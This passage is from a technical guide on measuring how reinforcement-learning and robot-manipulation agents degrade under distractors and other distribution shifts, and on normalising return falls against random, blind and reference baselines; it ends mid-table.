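All six versions faced the same kinds of scenes, so comparing them is informative even if the cause of the falls is uncertain. The most useful comparison is between the full method, whose performance fell by 11%, and the ablation that hides only the background, whose performance fell by 27%. That ablation still lets every distractor through, and the full method did not outperform it in training on this task. This suggests that suppressing distractors limited the fall, and the attention maps fit that explanation without proving it. An attention mask was not enough by itself, since the version without guidance fell further than the asymmetric baseline, which has no mask. The difference between 11% and 15% is much smaller and may not be reliable with five seeds.

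The 48% is hard to interpret because the baseline's state-predicting layer has a fixed number of outputs, enough only for the objects in a training scene. Extra objects make the true state longer than the layer can represent, so Salter and colleagues did not expect this baseline to extrapolate well. We can therefore infer little from its result about how it would handle the usual number of objects in unfamiliar colours.

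### What changed besides the number of objects

The added objects also had unseen colours and textures and, in JacoReach, stood on new arcs, so the falls in the table combine the effects of number, appearance and position. A developer who wants to reduce the 42% cannot tell whether to train with more objects, more colours or more varied positions.

The new positions may also have altered the task. In training, all objects are beyond the arm's reach, so no distractor can block it. Salter and colleagues do not give the radii of the new arcs, and objects on a smaller arc could come within reach or stand between the camera and the diamond. NavWorld avoids this problem because its distractors cannot block the agent and their positions were already random in training, but its test still changes the number and appearance of the distractors at the same time.

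Salter and colleagues also do not say whether the percentages refer to four extra objects, eight, or an average of the two. They do not state how many distractors an ordinary scene contains, so adding four could increase the number slightly or multiply it several times.

### A two-by-two test

A tester can separate number from appearance by running all four combinations. The success rates below are invented:

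| | Familiar appearance | New appearance |
|---|---|---|
| Usual number | 90% | 84% |
| Larger number | 78% | 54% |

A test with only the 90% and 54% conditions would find a fall of 36 points and leave its cause open. The other two conditions show that new appearance alone costs 6 points and a larger number alone costs 12. If the two effects simply added up, the combined score would be 72%. It is 18 points lower, and this extra loss is the interaction:

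interaction = 54 − 78 − 84 + 90 = −18

Half of the total drop therefore appears only when both factors change. This may be because the agent occasionally mistakes an unfamiliar object for the target, and a crowded scene gives it more chances to do so.

To test a new appearance with the usual number of distractors, the tester has to recolour or replace the existing ones. The JacoReach test had no such condition because only the added objects looked new. The tester also needs to apply the same rule at the usual and larger numbers of distractors, such as giving every distractor a new appearance. The target's position, the camera and everything else should stay the same across the four versions of each scene, so that differences between scenes do not obscure the effects of number and appearance.

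Adding new positions as a third factor doubles the number of conditions to eight. Six factors with two values each would need 64. A smaller design tests each factor alone and then all of them together, which takes eight conditions for six factors, including the unchanged one. This is enough to calculate each separate effect and the total interaction, but not to identify which factors interact.

### Falls by factor

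Early studies found large differences between factors. *The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) changed the camera, colours and background in six simulated control tasks, with the strength of each change set on a scale from 0 to 1. The best agents trained without these changes lost half their score at 0.2 on the camera scale, at 0.6 on the colour scale, and when a new background was blended in at a weight below 0.1. The three scales have no common unit, so these figures do not show that backgrounds matter more than cameras in general.

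*Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation* (Xie, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested a real robot that had learned to pick up objects by imitating people. Its success rate fell from 91.7% under familiar conditions to 80.6% with new distractors. It was 88.9% with a new background, 83.3% with new lighting, 52.8% with a new table texture and 45.8% with a new camera angle.

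Most such tests in 2025 and 2026 concern vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. Most learn from demonstrations instead of rewards, but the same questions of test design apply. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changes seven factors separately in LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks. The table gives the falls in success rate, in percentage points, for four of the ten models tested. Of the four, only RIPT-VLA has a final stage of reinforcement learning, which it adds to OpenVLA-OFT.

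| Factor changed | OpenVLA-OFT | RIPT-VLA | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 37.4 | 39.2 | 78.4 | 90.9 |
| Robot's starting pose | 59.9 | 60.8 | 87.6 | 44.9 |
| Wording of instruction | 15.6 | 17.4 | 33.2 | 23.4 |
| Lighting | 11.3 | 9.6 | 14.6 | 36.1 |
| Background texture | 4.7 | 7.1 | 15.7 | 15.2 |
| Image noise | 20.4 | 23.7 | 14.8 | 69.9 |
| Object layout | 20.0 | 21.0 | 23.8 | 60.9 |

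All four models started with success rates between 94% and 98%. Success rates fell by almost the same amount for OpenVLA-OFT and RIPT-VLA, so the reinforcement learning stage added little robustness here.

The layout factor has a similar flaw to the JacoReach test because it combines adding objects with moving the target. When Fei and colleagues separated the two, adding objects reduced success only slightly for five models, including RIPT-VLA, π0 and UniVLA, but moving the target reduced it sharply. Distractors therefore explain little of UniVLA's 60.9-point fall. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models had partly memorised the target's usual position.

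More recent models are less affected by some of these changes. According to the *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026), even models without pretraining on robot data match most pretrained ones when the lighting, background or instruction changes, but they do much worse when the robot's starting pose or the camera changes. In *RoboPRO*, Li, Eret and colleagues (2026) found that blur, lighting changes and shifted pixels did not reduce the average success of any of three models, but rewording the instruction reduced it by 6 to 8 points.

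Li and colleagues also replaced the obstacles in their scenes with unfamiliar ones. For their best model, π0.5, this changed success by less than 1 point, whereas the presence of obstacles lowered it by 9 points. This suggests that the number and position of obstacles matter more than their appearance, at least for a model with extensive visual pretraining. However, the average includes scenes without obstacles, which probably dilutes the effect of changing their appearance. The result also may not apply to agents that learned visual features from scratch, like those of Salter and colleagues.

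The size of a fall also depends on the agent's success rate before the change. *Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 tasks under 18 separate changes, one of which added distractors, and under all 18 together, with 200 episodes for each task and condition. Visual changes reduced the success of ACT, a small model without pretraining, by about 29% on average, compared with 8% to 10% for π0.5. These figures appear to be percentage points, because the paper reports both a 24.0% fall and a relative fall of 63.6% for one condition. On the two-armed tasks, ACT succeeded in 44.5% of episodes under normal conditions and π0.5 in only 12.6%. Part of π0.5's apparent robustness on these tasks may therefore reflect its lower starting point, although the averages leave out tasks with a normal success rate below 10%.

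The timing of a change also affects success rates. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) includes 22 changes made before the episode begins and 20 made during it. One of its 17 models, LingBot-VA, succeeded 56.7% of the time when the object that receives the target had moved before the start, but only 29.2% when it moved partway through. With camera changes, the model did worse when the change came before the start (6.3%) than when it came partway through (60.8%). A test with distractors present from the beginning therefore cannot replace one where an object appears while the arm is moving.

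Changes can also alter the ranking of methods. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports this for different sources of shift. In LIBERO-Pro2.0, FastWAM scored 97.8% under normal conditions, ahead of π0.5 at 93.3%, but with changes made before the start it scored 55.9%, behind π0.5 at 66.7%. A user could not tell from an overall average which changes were responsible.

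### When several factors change together

Whether a combination is worse than expected depends on how the tester calculates the expected score. In the invented example, subtracting both separate losses from 90% gives 72%. Multiplying the shares that remain gives almost the same result, 90% × (84/90) × (78/90) = 72.8%. The tester could also use the score with the more harmful factor alone, which is 78%. The combined score of 54% is below all three, but real results can be worse than one benchmark and better than another.

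Stone and colleagues predicted the combined effect of distractions by multiplying their separate effects. With moderate changes, one of their agents kept 52% of its normal score when only the camera changed, 91% when only colour changed and 83% when only the background changed. The product is 39%, but the agent kept only 13% when all three changed together. The combined score was below the product in all 16 of their comparisons. The agents also trained with the distractions in this experiment, so the result mainly concerns how distractions combine to make learning harder and is not evidence about extrapolation.

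Xie and colleagues instead compared success under each pair of factors with success under the more harmful factor alone, and reached a milder conclusion. New distractors on a new table texture gave 50.0% success, compared with 52.8% for the new texture alone. If the two effects had multiplied, success would have been 46%. The percentages are consistent with 36 attempts per condition. If so, the two results differ by one attempt, and the experiment could not have detected a modest interaction. Their simulations provide more evidence, with success in 16 of 21 pairs within 6% of its level under the more harmful factor alone.

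Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 trials per condition. Success was 71.75% with a changed layout, 39.10% with a changed starting pose and 24.40% with both. If the two changes acted independently, the combined rate would be the product of the separate rates, 28.1%. All 15 pairs scored below their products, and 12 of the differences were statistically significant. If some tasks are harder than others, failures under different changes tend to fall on the same tasks, which would raise the combined rate above the product. The lower rates are therefore fairly strong evidence that these changes make each other's effects worse.

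Testing the same scenes under every condition gives a more direct answer. Sawada and Kasahara (2026), in *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, used 400 fixed combinations of a task, a starting state and the settings for six changes. They ran each combination with every change alone and then with all six together. A combination that passes all six single tests but fails the joint one is an emergent failure. One that fails at least one single test but passes the joint one is a compensated success. If S_each is the share that passes all six single tests and S_joint the share that passes the joint test, then

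S_joint − S_each = rate of compensated successes − rate of emergent failures

The two rates can cancel out. In one case, they did not differ significantly even though 29.0% of the combinations changed outcome, so a tester who looked only at averages would have concluded that the joint test added nothing.

Some of these changes could be due to chance. A policy that succeeds at random 95% of the time, whatever the conditions, would pass all six single tests for about 74% (0.95^6) of the combinations. About 29% of the combinations would change outcome without any interaction, although nearly all of these would be compensated successes. Sawada and Kasahara repeated the runs for the policies that act partly at random and found similar rates, but chance failures would also produce similar rates across repeats. Running the same condition twice and counting the changed outcomes would show how much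 of the effect is chance.

### Raising the number of objects in steps

Testing only one larger number of distractors cannot show whether performance declines gradually or collapses at some point. Li and colleagues tested scenes with no obstacles and scenes with 6 to 15. From zero to six obstacles, the share of episodes completed without unsafe contact fell by 16 percentage points for π0.5 and by 21 for a second model, X-VLA. With more than six obstacles, the share changed little for either model. Most of the decline therefore happened between zero and six obstacles, a range in which they tested no intermediate levels.

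*Distracted Robot* (Rasouli, Alban and colleagues, 2025) tested 1 to 12 distractors in simulation. Success declined as the number rose to about five, then remained stable. On a real robot, where each test takes much longer, the study used 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. Doubling the number covers both ends of the range with few tests. If training scenes have four distractors, for example, a tester could add these numbers to four and use 4, 5, 6, 8, 12 and 20.

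The total number of distractors is not always the best measure. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) counts those close to the target, and success fell by more than half when there were five or more rather than none. Almost all of the decline came from picking or approaching the wrong object. Rasouli and colleagues also scored each scene for visual clutter, using variation in colour, contrast and orientation as seen from the robot and from above. This score predicted success well, but it combines number, appearance and arrangement, so it cannot separate their effects.

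As in an interpolation test, a level that every agent fails cannot be used to compare them. In *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026), blurring the image at three levels reduced success from 73.8% to 55.0%, 22.5% and 0%. Other changes did not always do more harm at higher levels, which is another reason to test several levels. With distractors, each larger scene should keep the objects from the smaller one and add more. Otherwise, the effect of an unlucky new arrangement could be mistaken for the effect of having more distractors.

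The tester also needs to know how many obstacles the training scenes contained. The main models in RoboPRO trained on both clear scenes and scenes with 6 to 15 obstacles, so their drops of 9 to 13 points reflect a difference between two parts of the training distribution. Li and colleagues tested extrapolation by training π0.5 only on clear scenes. On 12 tasks, it succeeded 71.2% of the time without obstacles and 23.8% with them. With the same amount of training data, half of it from cluttered scenes, the success rates were 77.9% and 50.2%.

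### Hidden targets and blocked paths

By definition, a distractor has no bearing on the task. An object that hides the target takes away information the agent needs, and an object in the arm's path changes which movements work. A simulator can usually check for hiding by rendering each scene with and without the distractors:

visible share = target pixels visible with distractors ÷ target pixels visible without them

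Rasouli and colleagues discarded scenes in which distractors hid more than half of the target or made it impossible to grasp. They also excluded objects that made the instruction ambiguous. The 50% limit was loose, because success dropped steeply as the hidden share of the target rose to about 20%, then levelled off. A test meant to measure only the confusion distractors cause should use a stricter limit or report scenes with a partly hidden target separately.

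Reporting results separately for scenes with and without hiding also needs care. Rasouli and colleagues give π0 success rates of 34.6% without hiding and 12.4% with it, but these add up to its overall rate of 47.0%. The other models' figures follow the same pattern, apart from one apparent misprint. Each figure therefore seems to be the number of successes in that group divided by the total number of scenes in both groups. If so, the two figures cannot be compared without knowing how many scenes each group contained.

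The tester can check for blocked paths by replaying a successful movement from the uncluttered scene with the distractors in place. If the arm hits nothing, the original solution still works. Otherwise, the tester can use a motion planner to look for another route, but the scene then also tests obstacle avoidance. Li and colleagues tested obstacle avoidance deliberately by placing obstacles in the space the arm normally sweeps through. Across their three models, unsafe contact occurred in 9–15% of episodes in clear scenes and 32–45% in cluttered ones.

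Contact with distractors can matter even in a test of visual clutter. Rasouli and colleagues counted any touch of a distractor as a collision, and the models π0 and CogACT collided in more than 80% of scenes. Recording how far the agent gets through a task helps distinguish an arm that reaches for the wrong object from one that finds the right object and knocks it over. The benchmark *REALM* (2025) measures this progress by dividing each skill into equally weighted stages.

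Automatic checks can miss errors in the scenes. In each of six rounds, reviewers for LIBERO-Pro2.0 watched two recorded attempts at each of 1,648 altered tasks. They corrected or removed tasks that the robot could not carry out or that no longer made sense.

Discarding scenes also changes the test. Crowded scenes fail the checks more often, so those that remain tend to have a target in an unusually open position. This can make adding distractors look less harmful than it is. The tester should report how many scenes were rejected at each level. It is better to choose the target's position first and redraw only the distractors until the scene passes, which keeps target positions the same across levels.

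### Fixing the levels in advance

A tester who chooses the number of distractors after seeing the results can make the drop in performance look large or small. Stone and colleagues chose their "easy" and "medium" settings by running experiments with the methods they were testing. This is a reasonable way to build a benchmark that leaves room for progress, but it means the size of the drop partly reflects their choice of settings.

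Fei and colleagues generated 14,000 altered tasks, tested several models on them and removed tasks that all or most models solved. They also balanced the types of change, which left 10,030 tasks. These steps had a modest effect on average scores. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate with a changed starting pose fell from 37.2% to 31.9%, and its other scores moved by at most 3.3 points. The difficulty levels are more of a problem. Level 1 contains the tasks that four chosen models all solved, and level 5 those that none of them solved, so those four models score lower at level 5 by definition. Only other models can provide independent evidence that the levels measure difficulty.

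Sawada and Kasahara set their levels without using the models' success rates. They tested changes of 2, 4 and 8 times a fixed scale for each setting, such as the typical spacing between the robot's starting positions. They assigned settings to scenes before evaluating any policy and used the same assignments for every policy. A tester adding distractors can likewise fix their numbers, the object lists and the limit on occlusion in advance, then save the finished scenes. If the levels need adjusting, the tester can use a pilot agent that is excluded from the final comparison.

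## Measuring the fall in return against a random agent

Returns have no natural zero, unlike success rates, where a robot that never succeeds scores 0%. Whoever writes the reward function decides where zero lies, and that choice can greatly change the percentage by which return falls.

Suppose an agent averages a return of 4 on its training scenes and 2 on scenes with extra distractors, while a random agent averages −6. The trained agent's return falls by 50%. If the designer adds a bonus of 10 to every episode, regardless of what happens in it, no agent has a reason to act differently, but the three returns become 14, 12 and 4, and the fall shrinks to 14%. If the designer instead subtracts 5 from every episode, the returns become −1, −3 and −11. Dividing the loss of 2 by −1 then gives a fall of −200%, which looks like a large improvement.

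In all three cases, the trained agent's return on the training scenes is 10 higher than the random agent's, and the fall in return is 20% of that difference.

### The normalised fall

Let A stand for the trained agent's average return and F, for floor, for the random agent's. The measure that Salter and colleagues used is then:

normalised fall = (A_train − A_test) / (A_train − F_train)

The choice of denominator can reverse a comparison between agents. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) altered Atari games by overwriting values in the console's memory. In one version of Pong, the opponent stands still while the ball travels towards the agent. The table uses their scores for PPO and C51, an agent that predicts a distribution of future rewards. The floor is −20.7, a random agent's score for Pong in *Improving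 Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026).

| Agent | Original Pong | Altered Pong | Raw fall | Normalised fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 18 | −15 | 183% | 85% |
| C51 | 5 | −13 | 360% | 70% |

C51 lost fewer points than PPO, but its raw percentage fall was about twice as large because its original score was close to zero.

To see why the normalised fall does not depend on the scale of the returns, suppose that the designer multiplies every reward by a positive number a and adds a constant b to every episode. Every average return R then becomes aR + b, for the trained agent and the random agent alike:

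[(aA_train + b) − (aA_test + b)] / [(aA_train + b) − (aF_train + b)] = a(A_train − A_test) / a(A_train − F_train)

The constant b cancels within the numerator and within the denominator, and a cancels between them. This works only if a and b are the same in training and testing. It also does not cover changes such as capping large rewards, which affect some episodes more than others.

Falls with the same denominator can also be added. If the agent in the first example averages 3.5 on unseen scenes from the training distribution, it loses 5% of its margin on the interpolation test and another 15% when the distractors appear, or 20% in total.

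Readers can sometimes recover the normalised fall from a paper that reports only scaled scores. Many papers scale returns so that a random agent scores 0 and a human or expert scores 1. If a paper uses the same two reference scores for training and testing, the human or expert score cancels, and the relative fall in the scaled score equals the normalised fall.

### A constant added at every step

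Adding a constant to the reward at every step shifts every episode's return by the same amount only if all episodes have the same length. JacoReach episodes end early when the hand reaches the diamond, so a good agent receives the constant fewer times than a poor one.

The step counts below are invented, and the returns are those of the first example:

| | Trained agent, training | Trained agent, test | Random agent, training | Normalised fall |
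|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps | 8 | 14 | 20 | |
| Original return | 4 | 2 | −6 | 20% |
| With 0.5 added per step | 8 | 9 | 4 | −25% |
| With 0.5 subtracted per step | 0 | −5 | −16 | 31% |

Adding a constant c to the reward at each step changes the numerator by c(L_train − L_test) and the denominator by c(L_train − L_random), where L is the average episode length. Both changes are zero if the three lengths are equal.

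It is reasonable for the result to change here, because the constant also changes the task. Adding 0.5 per step rewards an agent for delaying its arrival at the diamond, while a per-step penalty rewards it for hurrying. But two studies of the same reaching task can then report different normalised falls for identical behaviour, because only one of them penalises each step.

### Subtracting a floor on each side

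The normalised fall uses the random agent's score on the training instances only. Blüml and colleagues also subtract its score on the altered game from the trained agent's score there. They report the result as a change, so a fall is negative. With the sign reversed, their formula is:

two-floor fall = [(A_train − F_train) − (A_test − F_test)] / (A_train − F_train)

Rearranging the numerator gives (A_train − A_test) + (F_test − F_train), and therefore:

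two-floor fall = normalised fall + (F_test − F_train) / (A_train − F_train)

The two measures agree if and only if the random agent has the same average return on both sets of instances. A random agent ignores what it sees, so new colours, textures or distractors cannot change its average return unless they also change what its actions do or earn. In NavWorld, distractors cannot affect the agent, so its average return stays the same. The same should hold in JacoReach if the arm cannot hit any of the added objects. Any difference between the measured averages is then sampling error.

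The measures give different results when the shift changes the physics, the distances or the length of an episode. Suppose the tester moves the diamond further from the arm, so that every agent, however skilled, loses return at the start of the episode. If the trained agent drops from 4 to 0 and the random agent from −6 to −10, the normalised fall is 40%. The two-floor fall is 0%, because the trained agent is still 10 points ahead of the random agent.

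For shifts like this, the two-floor fall is the better main figure, since it removes the loss that even an agent with no skill would suffer, as well as any constant that only the test version adds to every agent's return. The normalised fall should still appear beside it, because a user who cares about the reward itself loses those 4 points whatever the cause.

The two-floor fall can mislead when the trained agent is already close to the best possible return. If the diamond moves nearer, the random agent might improve from −6 to −2 while the trained agent stays at 4 because it has little left to gain. The trained agent's margin over the random agent then shrinks from 10 to 6, a two-floor fall of 40%, although the trained agent performs as well as before. To detect this, we need an estimate of what a good agent could achieve on the test, as well as a floor.

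Ndir and colleagues measured the random agent's score separately for every context value in their tests. If gravity varies between test instances, a single average random-agent score for the whole test set can hide large differences between them.

### Both measures on real data

Keshari ran a random agent on the training and unseen levels of eight Procgen games, so readers can calculate both measures. The table uses the trained agents' returns given earlier for the interpolation tests, with actions sampled from the policy.

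| Game | Random agent, training levels | Random agent, unseen levels | Raw fall | Normalised fall | Two-floor fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 1.40 | 1.67 | 7% | 7% | 8% |
| FruitBot | −2.43 | −2.66 | 22% | 20% | 19% |
| Miner | 1.24 | 1.17 | 21% | 25% | 24% |
| CoinRun | 2.94 | 3.28 | 0.3% | 0.7% | 13% |
| Heist | 3.54 | 3.15 | 57% | 116% | 104% |

In StarPilot, FruitBot and Miner, the trained agents score so far above the random agent that the choice of measure hardly matters. In Heist, the trained agents did no better than the random agent on unseen levels, but the raw fall of 57% makes it look as if they kept almost half of their ability.

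The 13% fall for CoinRun is probably noise. The trained agents' return fell by only 0.02, and nearly all of the two-floor fall comes from the random agent scoring 0.34 more on the unseen levels. The random agent's two scores each have a standard error of about 0.24, so that difference could easily arise by chance. Subtracting a second floor adds a second source of error. When a shift is purely visual, a tester can avoid this by pooling the random agent's episodes from both sets into one floor.

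### Reading the scale

A normalised fall of 0% means that the average return did not change, and 50% means that the agent lost half of its margin over the random agent. At 100%, its test return equals the random agent's return on the training instances. A two-floor fall of 100% means instead that the trained agent and the random agent do equally well on the test instances.

The normalised fall can exceed 100% because a trained policy can score lower than a random agent. When Blüml and colleagues changed the colour of the player's boxer to red in the game Boxing, C51's score fell from 77 to −7. With the standard random score of 0.1, this is a normalised fall of 109%. The colour change doesn't affect a random agent's score, so C51 would probably have scored higher by acting at random.

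A value just above 100% is weaker evidence that trained agents do worse than a random one. Heist's 116% compares the trained agents' return on unseen levels with the random agent's return on the training levels, where the random agent happened to score higher than on the unseen levels. On the unseen levels, Keshari could not distinguish the trained agents from the random one, so they are at chance level, not below it.

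A negative value means that the agent scored higher on the test than in training. Keshari's StarPilot agents trained for only 8 million steps averaged 18.12 on training levels and 18.35 on unseen ones, a normalised fall of −1%, which is well within the noise. Large negative values usually mean that the test was easier. When Blüml and colleagues made the flying enemies in StarGunner stand still, the score of a deep Q-network rose from 59,269 to 235,031. A random agent may also hit more enemies when they stand still, and the two-floor fall allows for this.

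Some papers, such as *Knowledge-Guided Manipulation Using Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026), give a random policy a score of 0 and clip anything lower to 0. A fall calculated from clipped scores cannot exceed 100%, so a policy that has become worse than random looks the same as one that has fallen to the random level.

### When the trained agent barely beats random

The denominator is the trained agent's margin over the random agent in training. If this margin is close to zero, a small error in either score can change the result greatly.

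After 8 million steps, Keshari's Heist agents scored 4.42 on training levels, only 0.88 points more than the random agent's 3.54. They scored 1.54 points lower on unseen levels than on training levels, a normalised fall of 175% (1.54/0.88). The random agent's score has a standard error of 0.24. Lowering that score by one standard error gives a fall of 138%, and raising it by one gives 241%.

If the margin is negative, the sign of the result also flips. Keshari's Miner agents, when they always took their most probable action, averaged 1.21 on training levels, just below the random agent's 1.24. The formula turns their drop to 0.60 on unseen levels into −2,033%, which would suggest a twentyfold improvement.

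Testers should check that the agent is clearly better than random on the training instances before dividing the fall in return by its margin over the random agent. If it is not, the raw returns are more informative. When results are averaged across tasks, one task with a tiny margin can outweigh all the others. Dividing the average fall in return by the average margin avoids this if the tasks have similar reward scales.

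*The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), an early paper on Atari games, describes a "random-normalised" score, which divides an agent's score by the absolute value of the random agent's. In Freeway, where a random agent scores close to 0, scores of 10 to 20 became normalised scores in the thousands, while no learning agent got above 1 in Asteroids. The normalised score also changes when the designer adds a constant to the return. In the example at the start of this section, the trained agent's training score would be 4/6, or 0.67, before the bonus of 10 and 14/4, or 3.5, after it. Later papers may use "random-normalised" for this ratio or for a scale based on the margin over the random agent, so readers need to check the formula.

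### How the random agent draws its actions

In Procgen, a random agent can choose each of the 15 actions with equal probability. In robot control, an action is a list of continuous numbers, and there are several ways to choose them at random. Salter and colleagues do not say which method they used.

In a simplified reaching task, a hand moves along a line and starts 5 units from its target. Each action moves it by up to 1 unit in either direction, and the penalty at each of 20 steps is the square of the hand's distance from the target. If the hand's displacement from its start under a random agent averages zero, the expected penalty at a given step is 25 plus the variance of that displacement.

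A number drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 has a variance of 1/3. If the agent draws a new action at every step, many of the movements cancel out, and the variance of the hand's position after t steps is t/3. This adds 70 to the total loss over the episode, compared with a hand that never moves. If the agent draws one action and repeats it throughout, the variance is t²/3, which adds about 957.

| Policy used as the floor | Return | Normalised fall if a trained agent drops from −100 to −200 |
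|---|---|---|
| Hand stays still | −500 | 25% |
| New random action at every step | −570 | 21% |
| One random action repeated throughout | −1,457 | 7% |

The trained agent behaves identically in all three rows. A random agent with a lower return makes the trained agent's margin look larger and its fall smaller, so a tester could make an agent appear robust by choosing a random agent that performs especially badly. A sensible default is a random agent that acts as often as the trained agent and draws a new action from the full permitted range at every step.

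Published scores for random agents on simulated robots can be well below zero. *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists −289 for HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, and −70 for the four-legged Ant. HalfCheetah's reward subtracts a penalty for large motor commands, so an agent that sends no commands should score close to 0 and beat the random agent. Measuring from 0 instead of −289 makes little difference to an agent near the listed optimum of 10,574, but it would halve the margin of an agent that scores 289.

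A network with untrained weights is sometimes also called a random agent, but it is a poor lower baseline for a visual test. Its actions depend on the image, so its score can change even if only the colours change.

### Constant and blind policies

A random agent is a weak opponent. *The Arcade Learning Environment* also includes a policy that repeats one action throughout a game, and another that repeats one action 95% of the time and otherwise acts at random. For both, the table gives the result for whichever action worked best in each game:

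| Game | Random | One action | Mostly one action | Best learning agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 288 | 650 | 338 | 987 |
| Seaquest | 108 | 160 | 451 | 665 |
| Boxing | −1 | −25 | −10 | 44 |
| H.E.R.O. | 712 | 0 | 148 | 6,459 |

In Asterix, repeating one action beat a human beginner, who scored 620. Across 55 games, the learning agents of 2012 beat all the simple policies tested in only 40. In Tennis and Double Dunk, the best policy was to do nothing, because an agent that does not play cannot lose points. Current agents are far stronger, but someone testing a new environment or a short training run can still find that a learning agent fails to beat a simple policy.

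None of the three simple policies is always the strongest, so running several is worthwhile. The tester should choose the best constant action on the training instances and keep it for the test. Choosing it again on the test instances would give the floor an advantage the trained agent lacks.

A blind policy is a stricter baseline still. It learns by reinforcement learning, but the tester hides all its observations, so it can learn only which actions tend to bring reward. Cobbe and colleagues used such policies to set the lower end of the standard Procgen scale. *History Compression via Language Models in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes how to compute this lower end for other Procgen settings by training the usual agent on fully masked images with 10 seeds and averaging the final performance.

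Papers sometimes describe the floor incorrectly. *Impoola* (2025) uses the Procgen scale but describes its minimum as the score of a random agent rather than a blind one. The two scores differ substantially in CoinRun, where the blind floor is 5 and Keshari's random agent averaged about 3. A policy that has learned to keep running and jumping to the right can reach many coins without seeing them.

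A stricter floor can change the result greatly, as it does for Keshari's Dodgeball agents. They averaged 1.69 on training levels and 1.09 on unseen ones. The normalised fall is 54% with the random agent's 0.57 as the floor and 316% with the blind floor of 1.5. The second figure is so high mainly because the agents had hardly learned to use what they saw. For StarPilot after 25 million steps, the corresponding falls are 7% and 8%.

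In a test with visual distractors, an agent's margin over a blind policy, which receives no images, is the part of its return that depends on seeing. With the blind policy's score as the floor, the fall in return is the share of that margin lost when the distractors are added. A frozen blind policy scores the same under purely visual changes, as do constant and random policies. If the physics changes, the tester should say whether the blind policy trained on the original version or the changed one.

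The random agent should remain the standard floor because it needs no training and is easy to reproduce. A constant or blind policy is worth adding where it scores noticeably higher than the random agent.

### Borrowed reference scores

Many papers take the random agent's score from earlier work. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* uses random and human scores from 2015 and notes that they do not come from its own runs. *ANO* (2026) sets the random score for Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, to 0 because it is negligible.

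This is usually harmless when agents score far above a random agent, but random scores depend on the test conditions. For Asterix, the 2015 value is 210, while *The Arcade Learning Environment* gives 288. The random agent in that paper chose a new action on every frame, and choosing less often could change the score.

A borrowed score is less suitable for an altered environment, because it describes the original one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) keeps the human score unchanged for altered Atari games, but acknowledges that testing people on each version would be better. Random scores are much easier to measure. According to Keshari, running the random agent takes only minutes. Blüml and colleagues say in their main text that they measured random scores on both the original and altered games, but in their appendix they say that the random scores used in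 their human-normalised results came from an earlier study. Anyone recomputing those results needs to know which account is right.

### Numbers to report

A percentage alone does not allow readers to change the floor or the formula. Salter and colleagues plot the returns but give only the falls as numbers, so anyone who wants to recalculate them has to read values off a chart. A report should include:

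- the trained agent's average return on the training instances, on the interpolation test and at each level of the extrapolation test, separately for each training seed
- the random agent's average return on the same sets of instances, with the number of episodes and the standard error
- the distribution from which the random agent draws its actions, and how often it draws a new one
- the average episode length for both agents on every set, which lets readers work out the effect of a constant per step
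- the full reward function, including any step penalty, completion bonus or cap
- the rule by which the trained agent chooses its actions
- the returns of the best constant action and, if available, a blind policy, with a note on how the tester obtained them
- the formula for the fall, with its values left unclipped

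## Telling a harder test from a weaker policy

A random agent's score marks the bottom of a test's scale, but not the top. If a change to the environment lowers the best possible return, even a trained agent that plays perfectly will score lower. Subtracting the random agent's score does not correct for this when that score is close to zero both before and after the change.

Raw returns can mislead when tests offer different numbers of points. *Generalization of Reinforcement Learners with Working and Episodic Memory* (Faulkner, Hansen and colleagues, 2019), from DeepMind, tested agents on a memory task called Arbitrary Visuomotor Mapping, in which each picture is paired with a direction. The screen indicates the direction when a picture first appears, and the agent has to remember it when the picture returns. Each look in the right direction earns a point. An episode had 50 trials in training,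 and 40 and 75 in the two held-out versions. The main agent averaged 50, 40 and 74 points respectively, and human players scored the maximum each time. The agent was therefore nearly perfect in all three versions, although its raw return was 20% lower than in training on one held-out version and nearly half as high again on the other.

### A scale with a top and a bottom

A reference agent is a person, planner or specially trained agent whose score shows what can be achieved on a given test. Let H be its average return, A that of the agent under test and F that of the random agent, all on the same set of instances:

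reference score = (A − F) / (H − F)

An agent at the random level gets 0%, and one that matches the reference gets 100%. Scores can exceed 100% because a reference is rarely the best possible player. When the reference is a person, researchers usually call the result the human-normalised score.

The table applies the formula to the memory task. The simpler agent lacks the main agent's long-term store of past events. The random agent scored 0.06 on all three versions.

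| | Training | 40 trials | 75 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human return | 50.00 | 40.00 | 75.00 |
| Main agent, return | 50.00 | 39.99 | 74.32 |
| Main agent, reference score | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Simpler agent, return | 33.35 | 27.20 | 32.34 |
| Simpler agent, reference score | 67% | 68% | 43% |

With 75 trials, 25 more points were available than in training, but the simpler agent's return was 3% lower. Its reference score fell by about a third, so the small drop in return is not good evidence of successful transfer.

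A short identity separates the two effects. The share of its margin over the random agent that an agent keeps is the product of two ratios:

(A_test − F_test) / (A_train − F_train) = skill ratio × room ratio

The skill ratio is the reference score on the test divided by the reference score in training. The room ratio, (H_test − F_test) / (H_train − F_train), measures how much more or less the reference agent could earn on the test than in training. Multiplying the two ratios gives the share of its margin that an agent keeps. With 75 trials, the simpler agent kept 97% of its margin because its skill ratio was 0.65 and the room ratio was 1.50. The share kept equals 1 minus the two-floor fall, so the two-floor fall alone cannot show whether the policy was weaker or the test had less to earn.

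### People, planners and specially trained agents

| Reference | Cost | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
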